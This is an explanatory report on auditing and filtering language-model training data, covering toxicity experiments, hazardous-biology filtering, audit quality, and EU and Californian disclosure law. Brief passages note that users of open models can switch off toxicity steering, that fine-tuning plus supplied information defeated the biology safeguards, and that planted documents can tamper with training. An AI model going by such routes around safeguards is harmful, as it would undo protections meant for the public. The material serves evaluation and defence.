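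They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was steering, which finds a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with toxic text and counteracts it while the model writes. The table gives average toxicity scores out of 100, again from Perspective, on one set of test prompts.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
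| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it before any treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained on few examples of toxic text may represent toxicity with the same internal activity as unrelated ideas, so suppressing it disturbs those ideas too. With more examples, the model forms a more distinct representation of toxicity, which developers can suppress with less damage. The researchers found some evidence for this when they used simple classifiers to identify toxic text from the models' internal activity. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate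 on average for a model trained with 4chan text.

Steering became less effective when the share of 4chan text rose above 10 per cent, and Li and colleagues say other developers would have to find the right share by experiment. Strong steering also made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

The results don't settle whether developers should filter toxic text, although the paper describes them as a definitive answer. The models were small, the toxic text came from one forum, and with only two training runs per mixture, the differences could be partly due to chance. Anyone who downloads an open model can also turn off the steering, and would then have the more toxic version.

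Li and colleagues also tested two kinds of tagging. One put a toxicity score after each text, and the other put a sentence before it saying whether it was toxic. When they used the model, they asked for non-toxic text in the same format. On the prompts in the table, toxicity fell from 41.4 to 22.0 with scores and 19.0 with sentences. On a second set of prompts, it fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 with scores and 30.1 with sentences. A team that chooses tagging therefore needs to test it on the kind of requests its users will make.

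### Removing hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a filter could keep a model from learning facts related to biological weapons. They were mainly concerned with open models, whose developers cannot monitor users or stop them from retraining a copy.

In one study, a strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier in the final stage of training to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged, which cut removals at that stage from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

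The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, with some text repeated to replace what was removed, so filtering did not reduce the amount of training. They then tested the models with harmless multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

The filtered models did poorly on those questions, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, the filtered models had not reached the unfiltered model's level of knowledge. Safeguards added after pretraining had failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

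The filtered model can still use the missing information if someone puts it into the prompt or connects the model to a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that both supplied the information this way and fine-tuned the model. The models were also far weaker than today's best, and a stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology.

### Matching the action to the harm

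The experiments on toxic text and on biology seem to give opposite advice because they concern different kinds of harm. Toxicity is a way of speaking. A model has to know what an insult is to avoid one, and most chatbot users are not trying to elicit insults. Instructions for a weapon are information that a few people will work hard to extract. Later training may only hide that information, while a model that never learned it can reveal much less of it.

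A developer could reasonably keep some toxic text, tag it, and rely on later training to limit toxic output, while removing text about hazardous biology before pretraining. The case for keeping toxic text is weaker if the developer plans to release the model openly, because other people can undo the later training.

Some material has to be deleted almost regardless of its effect on the model. Copies of illegal images, such as those in LAION-5B, continue to harm the people shown even if a model would never reproduce them. A passport scan also has to be deleted, because tagging it would preserve what its owner wants removed.

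Tampering calls for removing nearly all the planted documents, because a few can be enough to affect even a large model. A filter that catches half of them may achieve little. Under-representation calls for adding text. If a dataset has too little text about older people, deleting other documents would improve the percentages, but the model would still have only the same few examples to learn from.

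### Acting early or waiting for experiments

Díaz and colleagues argue that teams sometimes have to act without knowing exactly what a change will do. Training large models costs too much for anyone to test every option, and waiting can let a harmful dataset into many products. They consider some patterns, such as the overwhelmingly sexual material attached to the word "Asian", bad enough to correct without further proof.

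C4's word list is a good reason to wait, since the people who used it also had a plausible worry and an easy remedy. Longpre and colleagues add that a filter's effects on a model are not obvious from the text it removes.

The decision should depend mainly on which mistake the team can undo. If the team filters a copy and keeps the original, it can easily reverse a bad filter until training starts, but it cannot recall an open model that has learned something dangerous. Early removal is therefore sensible for hazardous biology and necessary for illegal images, even if the filter also removes some harmless documents. For toxicity, stereotypes and writing style, the team can usually run an experiment first.

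Such experiments can be cheap. Li and colleagues trained each of their 12 models in under 12 hours on 16 processors. At about $2 per processor-hour, the rate for the larger Olmo 3 model, each of Li's models would cost less than $400 and all 12 less than $5,000. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of retraining Olmo 3 because of a bad filter.

Tests on small models can miss problems that appear in larger ones, however. When Longpre and colleagues trained models on web text from different years, those with 1.5 billion parameters did worse on tasks from other years, but those with 20 million parameters showed no consistent effect. The team should take seriously any problem found in a small model, but a good result does not prove that the full-size model will be fine.

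### A procedure for changing a dataset

Suppose the charity building a chatbot for disabled people finds that 2 per cent of its two million forum posts are demeaning, and considers removing them with a classifier.

The team first writes down its prediction that the filter will remove about 2 per cent of all posts and no more than 4 per cent of posts whose writers say they are disabled. It also predicts that the chatbot will produce fewer demeaning answers and still recognise abuse when a user describes it. Before deleting anything, someone reads 200 of the posts that the filter would remove. If 60 of them were written by disabled people describing insults they have received, the rule needs an exception.

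Next, the charity trains a small model on each of four versions of the data: the original, the filtered version, a version that keeps the demeaning posts but tags them, and a version with the same number of posts removed at random. Comparing the filtered and random versions separates the effect of losing demeaning posts from the effect of having less data. The team trains each version several times, because two runs on identical data can differ by chance. It also gives every model the same later training that the finished chatbot will receive, because a team that skipped this step in Li's experiment would have chosen the wrong dataset.

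If the filter still looks worthwhile, the team applies it to a copy of the dataset and measures the result by group, always comparing it with the original two million posts. The team should also repeat the audit's other measurements, since the filter may have changed them. For example, removing demeaning posts might halve the number of posts about wheelchair users.

The team then records the classifier version, the threshold, the reason for the removal, the person who approved it, the number of posts removed from each group, and an identifier for every removed post. Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting what filters exclude from web datasets as well as what remains. The charity should keep the removed posts in restricted storage, if it can lawfully do so, so that later auditors can examine them. If any of the material is illegal, the team has to follow the law on reporting and destroying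 it.

Some questions will remain open, and the auditors should make them specific enough for the people who test the finished chatbot to check. For example, they could report that the filter removed 9 per cent of posts describing abuse, and ask the testers to use 200 realistic messages to check whether the chatbot responds helpfully when a user reports being insulted. This is more useful to testers than a note that mentions only "possible bias against disabled users". The auditors should also name the person who will run the test and set a date for it before launch. If the chatbot does badly, the charity can restore the removed posts from storage, tag them and retrain it.

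## Telling a useful audit from a box-ticking one

A box-ticking audit meets a formal requirement but could not have changed any decision. It can still be long, accurate and well presented, so these qualities don't show that an audit is useful. Seven questions are a better test, and a reader can answer most of them from the report alone.

### Questions to ask of an audit report

In a useful audit, the auditors name a decision before they measure anything. They state in their report who had to decide what, and by when. The best evidence that they named the decision first is a plan dated before the results.

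A reader can check whether any result could have changed the decision the audit was meant to inform by imagining the worst plausible figure in place of the real one. If the report sets no threshold and the company has already announced the launch, the figure probably didn't matter.

In a useful audit, the auditors explain why they chose to measure some things and left others out. Even "We had no classifier for Polish" is much better than no explanation, because the reader then knows that a question is still open.

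A useful audit gives error rates for each group, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose a toxicity classifier wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless posts by disabled people, who wrote 5 per cent of a collection, and 1.5 per cent of everyone else's. Its overall false-alarm rate is only about 1.9 per cent.

Someone else should be able to repeat a useful audit. They would need the dataset version, the sampling method, the labelling guidelines and the software settings. If the data are confidential, a separate team in the same company can repeat the audit.

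In a useful audit, each finding has an owner with a deadline and the power to act. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models applies a similar idea to the most serious risks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies that sign must allocate four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people who hold them enough money, staff, information and computing power. The same division would suit datasets, where the person who repairs a filter should not be the only one who checks it.

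A useful audit includes measuring the data again after changing it, because filters can create new gaps. The statement "we removed the flagged posts" doesn't show how the removal affected the data.

The first two questions determine whether an audit was box-ticking. The others mostly help a reader decide how far to trust it, and a good audit can fail some of them. For example, nobody could responsibly publish the links to child abuse images in LAION-5B, so most outsiders could not repeat the search that found them. Outside auditors may not know who will make a decision, or when, but they can still say whom they are addressing and what they want done.

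### Two invented reports on one dataset

The two reports below are fictional, as is TownTalk, a collection of a million English and 200,000 Polish posts from local forums. In both reports, a city council is considering whether to use TownTalk to train an assistant for residents.

> *Invented report A.* The head of digital services must decide by 1 May whether to train the assistant on all of TownTalk, a filtered copy or none of it. On 10 March, before measuring anything, we agreed to filter the posts if more than 0.5 per cent contained a private person's address or phone number, and to reject the collection if more than 0.1 per cent still did afterwards. We looked for these details because the assistant could repeat them to strangers. We did not measure insults, because the council will filter the assistant's answers. We read 4,000 random posts in each language and found private details in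 36 English posts and 40 Polish ones, which is about 0.9 per cent of the collection. Our filter caught 33 of the 36 but only 24 of the 40. We added Polish address formats, filtered again, and read 4,000 new posts in each language from what remained. We found no private details, so the remaining rate is probably below 0.1 per cent in both languages. The revised filter wrongly removes 1 per cent of harmless English posts and 2 per cent of harmless Polish ones. Before launch, the data protection officer will ask the assistant for 200 residents' addresses, and can stop the launch. The council's internal auditors have the dataset version, sampling code, reading guide and filter settings.

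> *Invented report B.* Dataset: TownTalk, 1.2 million posts, multilingual. Purpose of review: responsible AI compliance. Does the dataset contain personal information? It may contain some. We apply industry-standard filtering. Does it contain offensive content? Automated screening rated 98.7 per cent of posts safe. Known biases: like all web data, the dataset may reflect biases in society. Recommended action: users should exercise appropriate caution. Outcome: approved. Owner: Responsible AI Team. Next review: as needed.

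| Question | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision named beforehand? | Yes, with a date and a decision-maker | No, only "compliance" |
| Could a result have changed it? | Yes, through two thresholds | No sign of it |
| Targets and omissions justified? | Yes, for private details and insults | No |
| Error rates by group? | Yes, for each language | None at all |
| Can others repeat it? | Yes, inside the council | No, it does not name the screening tool |
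| Owner for each finding? | An officer who can stop the launch | A whole team, with no task |
| Measured again? | Yes, on 8,000 new posts | No |

Everything in report B could be true, and its 98.7 per cent sounds reassuring, but nobody has to examine the 15,600 posts that the screening did not rate safe. Readers also wouldn't learn that the council's first filter missed 40 per cent of the private details in Polish posts. Report B might take an hour to write, while the reading for report A would take more than 130 hours at half a minute per post.

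A reader could reasonably criticize Report A for not measuring insults in the data, since a filter on the assistant's answers may miss some. But the report gives a reason that the reader can dispute.

### Do forms change anything?

The evidence that documentation forms improve datasets is thin. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on dataset documentation, which together proposed 51 tools. Some of the tools' designers wanted creators to reflect on their choices, others wanted users to be able to scrutinise a dataset before adopting it, and a third group wanted to tidy up badly organised data. Designers in all three groups generally offered no evidence that their tools achieved these aims, although later studies tested some of the more popular ones.

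Thirty of the 51 proposals did not mention involving the people the tools were for. Ten described asking these people for their views, and only two described using those views in the design.

The forms can also require information that the person filling them in doesn't have. For example, an engineer may need records from a supplier or the personnel department to say how much data collectors were paid. About half the tools now automate at least part of the work, but someone still has to check the output. The review, which covers work in English found by early 2025, shows that the benefits are mostly untested rather than disproved.

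*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) found the same gap in a wider set of tools. The 37 publications it analysed mostly tested whether people found a tool easy to use, often in small laboratory studies, and not whether it changed what they built. The paper points to education, where an American government agency set up a clearinghouse to judge the evidence for teaching methods. A company could run its own small trial by using a new form in a random half of its dataset reviews, then counting how many datasets in each half changed before training. A trial with 40 reviews would detect only a large effect, but it would still provide more evidence than most designers have for their tools.

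For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people outside technology companies between July and October 2023, 13 from civil society and six from law or regulation. Each looked through a document that a company had published, such as a data card or a model card, which describes a trained model. The interviewees thought such documents were worth having, but said they serve companies' needs before those of the people affected. They also said that companies publish them for their least troubling models, that disclosure often replaces a remedy, and that the wording shifts responsibility to users. One researcher described powerful technology being released with thin documentation that gets "the boxes checked".

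The interviews also suggest why so much documentation resembles report B. A company's lawyers may not want staff to write down a known harm, because the record could later prove that the company knew about it. This makes a vague answer safer than an honest one. Some participants wanted companies to have a protected way of showing unfinished systems to outsiders, which would reduce the incentive to be vague.

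Sixteen of the 19 participants worked in the United States, and most of the documents they discussed describe models rather than datasets. Some people refused to take part because the researchers were working at Microsoft. Kawakami and colleagues therefore suspect that their participants were friendlier to industry than most, which makes the participants' criticisms more convincing.

### Which audits get a response

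Birhane and colleagues studied what happened after audits, drawing on 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and examples from journalism, civil society, government, law firms and consultancies. Journalism had the most visible effects. For instance, work by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using one of its audience tools for housing advertisements.

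Dataset audits led to a few prominent withdrawals, but their other effects were often unclear. Auditors may not always have sought a particular response. Only 9 per cent of audit abstracts mention accountability, while 39 per cent mention bias.

Audits seemed to achieve more when they named a target, made specific demands and said whom they expected to act. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set the audit's scope. Critics found the audit too general to support any demand. HireVue later said it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a campaign group had complained to a federal regulator.

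An audit's goals, scope and communication mattered more than whether the auditor worked inside or outside the company, or whether the audit came before or after release. Insiders can see the data but may fail to persuade their managers, while outsiders can speak freely but are easy to ignore.

This advice is useful, but it rests on examples. Birhane and colleagues did not calculate what share of audits led to change, and outside academia they chose prominent organisations, whose successes are easy to find. Journalists may also pick cases that are likely to provoke a response. A specific demand probably helps, since a vague one is hard for a company to comply with, but nobody has measured how much it helps.

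### The case for standard forms

Forms are still useful because they set a minimum standard for what gets recorded. Hospitals use checklists for patient safety, and inspectors can use the completed lists to confirm that staff followed the rules. A dataset form can likewise make a hurried team record the licence and the collection date. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies. They write that some facts, such as how annotators worked or which reviews took place, cannot be recovered by inspecting the finished system. These facts may be lost if nobody writes them down at the time.

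Standard questions also make answers comparable. In *EU AI Act*, the blogger Kieran Maynard has turned companies' published summaries of training data into a single dataset with a row for every field. That would be nearly impossible if each company had chosen its own questions.

Mandatory documentation has an underrated advantage: it gives staff leverage. An engineer who asks for two weeks to check a dataset may be refused. But if the company will not approve training until a mandatory field is filled in, the engineer can cite that rule to an unhelpful manager. Winecoff and Bogen also describe how documents can help compliance staff compare a proposed use with company policy, and help teams with different expertise discuss risks.

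General forms also have practical drawbacks. They include some questions that do not fit the dataset and omit others that do. Filling them in takes time that the team could spend reading the data, and people can mistake a completed form for approval. Birhane and colleagues note the worry that companies will use audits as a smokescreen, and companies could use forms the same way.

On balance, a short form is worth having for questions with definite answers, provided that work stops when a field is empty or evasive. Questions about harm need a measurement attached. A form can include a field for that measurement and another for the result that would have stopped the project. The SoUnD planning fields, which pair every output with an action, come close to this.

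### What the law asks for

Laws can make forms binding in a way that company policies often don't. But the main rules on training data mostly require developers to describe the data, and only one comes close to requiring an audit.

| Rule | Applies to | What it asks about data | Measurement required? | Who sees the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | High-risk systems, such as hiring software | Examine data for bias and gaps; use relevant, representative data with as few errors as possible | In effect, but with no set metric | Regulators |
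| EU AI Act, Annex XI | General-purpose models | Origin, amount, selection and cleaning; methods for detecting bias | Amounts; methods for finding bias, not results | Regulators, on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | General-purpose models | A public summary on an official template | Size, in broad bands | Everyone |
| California's AB 2013 | Generative AI offered to Californians | Twelve items on sources, contents and processing | Number of items, in ranges | Everyone |

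Article 10 of the EU AI Act is the exception because nobody can show that data are representative without counting something. It sets no pass mark, and it covers only the data used to develop high-risk systems. It was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The current dates are in the consolidated Act.

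According to the European Commission, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Kieran Maynard explains that providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to publish a summary. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

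The deadline seems to have had some effect. OpenAI's summaries for two older models, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), are dated 29 and 30 July 2026. Maynard found no summaries using the template from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI, though the post is undated and they may have published some since.

### What companies have filed

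The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents the template as a "common minimal baseline". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a completed one can reveal. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. Of the large public datasets OpenAI used, it names only Common Crawl. The template asks for the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI lists only kinds of site, such as "region-specific portals". The summary says OpenAI's measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, fingerprint matching and classifiers, but does not say how much they removed. LAION, by comparison, published the number of links it had deleted from LAION-5B.

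Part of the problem is that the template's size bands are too wide. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it includes both C4 and the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, which is nearly 40 times larger.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) note in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that public summaries of training content are meant to help people exercise their rights, including copyright and data protection rights. A photographer who wants to know whether OpenAI used a particular website cannot find out from a list of website types.

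California requires even less. Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013, now section 3111 of the California Civil Code, has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. It covers systems released since 2022, with exemptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law does not define "high-level", and Mondaq notes that it sets no specific penalty.

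OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published something by the deadline. The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents and found that neither names a specific dataset, although Anthropic's explains each item more fully. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Tyler Johnston argues that a chatbot wrote Anthropic's document. His evidence is the formatting, which suggests this but does not prove it. Inflection AI, a smaller company, answered item by item, but its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) describes its sources only as publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary datasets.

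OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long. The law requires OpenAI to say whether the datasets include personal information, and OpenAI replies that some of its data "may include" it. Report B contains the same answer.

The two OpenAI filings give different start dates. The European one gives about March 2013 for the start of crawling, while the Californian one gives about 2018 for the start of data collection. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the earlier date may refer to pages that someone else had archived. Neither filing explains the discrepancy, which a reader could notice only because the two forms included similar questions.

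Even these modest duties are in dispute. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law while the case continues. The judge criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, supports the law in a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that the law helps users make informed decisions.

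### Auditing data that outsiders cannot see

Outside auditors who have only filings like these have to look for indirect evidence. They can sometimes show that a particular text was in the training data by giving a model the opening of a distinctive document, with web search switched off, and checking whether the model continues it word for word.

Suppose a publisher tries this with 1,000 articles and the model reproduces long passages from 30 of them. That cannot be coincidence, so the model almost certainly learned those passages from some copy, though perhaps one on another website. The other 970 articles may have been in the data too, because models do not memorise everything they are trained on. The test can therefore prove that text was present but not that it was absent, and the publisher still does not know what share of its articles the developer used, let alone what share of the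 whole dataset they make up.

Statistical tests based on the probabilities a model assigns to words can detect fainter traces of training data. They need comparison texts that are similar but were certainly not in the training data, and these are hard to find. Articles published after the model was trained, for instance, differ because they cover newer events. Many commercial services also do not provide the probabilities.

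Website owners can also check their server records to see which companies' crawlers visited, though the records don't show what the companies did with the pages. Owners can plant an invented phrase on a page and later test whether a model reproduces it, but this works only if the phrase was there before the developer collected the data.

None of this would have produced an estimate like the one for résumés in CommonPool, which required a random sample of the data itself. Outsiders can study an open dataset instead, but Birhane and colleagues observe that the company can then reply that its own data are different.

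A developer could allow more than this without handing over its data. It could run an auditor's software on its own machines, return only the totals, and let the auditor read a random sample on site. The auditor would have to draw the sample from a complete index, since a developer that chose the files could leave out the worst ones. If the developer had published a digital fingerprint of the dataset when training began, the auditor could confirm that the dataset hadn't changed since, but not that the model had trained on that dataset alone.

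Regulators can demand answers that outsiders cannot. Mätzler reports that the AI Office also has channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so an employee who knows that a filing is wrong can report it. But what the office learns may stay confidential, and the public may see only the summary.

### Permissions that change after the audit

An audit can go out of date even if nobody touches the dataset. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, showed this for permission to use web pages. They examined about 14,000 web domains behind the text datasets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Nearly 4,000 of these domains contributed the most text, and the other 10,000 were chosen at random. They traced each site's rules from January 2016 to April 2024 using monthly copies from the Internet Archive.

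They looked at the rules in each site's terms of service and in its robots.txt, a file in which the owner tells automated crawlers which pages to leave alone.

In mid-2023, about 1 per cent of the tokens in the three datasets came from domains whose robots.txt fully blocked at least one of the AI developers or web archives in the study. By April 2024 the share had risen to between 5 and 7 per cent. Among the largest domains it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent in a year, and among the large news sites from 3 to nearly 45 per cent. An audit in early 2023 that found 99 per cent of C4 open under robots.txt would have been about right, but a company relying on it a year later would have been wrong, even though the text of C4 had not changed since 2019.

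How much of the data is restricted also depends on who wants to use it. Among C4's largest sources, sites with 25.9 per cent of the tokens blocked OpenAI's crawlers, while sites with 4.1 per cent blocked Meta's. The headline figures count a site as restricted if it blocks any of the organisations, so they overstate the restrictions most of those organisations face.

By April 2024, terms of service that restrict crawling covered 45 per cent of C4, and they often contradicted the same site's robots.txt. Robots.txt is not legally enforceable by itself, but terms of service may be. Longpre and colleagues take no position on whether a site's earlier lack of restrictions amounted to consent. An auditor can avoid settling that question by reporting two figures, one based on the rules when the page was collected and one based on the rules now.

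The researchers forecast that another 2 to 4 per cent of the three datasets' tokens would become fully restricted by April 2025. Such changes directly affect developers like OpenAI, which says in its summary for GPT-6 Astra that it also applies robots.txt signals for its crawler to public datasets, where the signals are available. Under that policy, the usable part of an old dataset shrinks whenever another site blocks the crawler.

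A count of exact duplicates in a fixed file stays correct, but findings that depend on permissions, working links or lists of slurs go out of date. An audit report should therefore date each measurement and state what would call for a new one, such as another training run or the passing of a year.

### When a published metric becomes a goal

Repeating a measurement is less informative if people have been working to improve the number. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become worse when people use it as a target.

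Suppose a company publishes the share of documents that its toxicity classifier flags, and pays bonuses for lowering it. A dataset has a million documents, of which 30,000 are hateful. The classifier flags 80 per cent of the hateful documents and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. That makes 24,000 hateful documents and 19,400 harmless ones, so the published share is 4.3 per cent.

If the team deletes everything the classifier flagged, the score falls to zero. The dataset has improved, but it still contains 6,000 hateful documents, about 0.6 per cent of what is left, and it has lost 19,400 harmless ones. The team can no longer use the score to detect either problem. A team that cared only about the score could instead halve it without removing any hateful documents, by adding a million pages of appliance manuals that the classifier never flags.

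Documentation has the same weakness. If a company tracks the share of form fields that staff complete, report B scores 100 per cent.

Companies can make such targets harder to game. They can publish the number of hateful documents beside the percentage, which would expose the trick with the manuals. They can also have people label a fresh random sample after every change. This would reveal much of what the classifier misses, at least when the problem is common enough to appear in the sample. An auditor can also withhold a second classifier or word list from the team until it has finished its changes.

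Others can't repeat an audit while its classifier is hidden. The auditor can publish the classifier once the decision is final and use a different one for the next audit. Running both classifiers on the old dataset keeps the two audits comparable, and the same method works for a revised list of terms.
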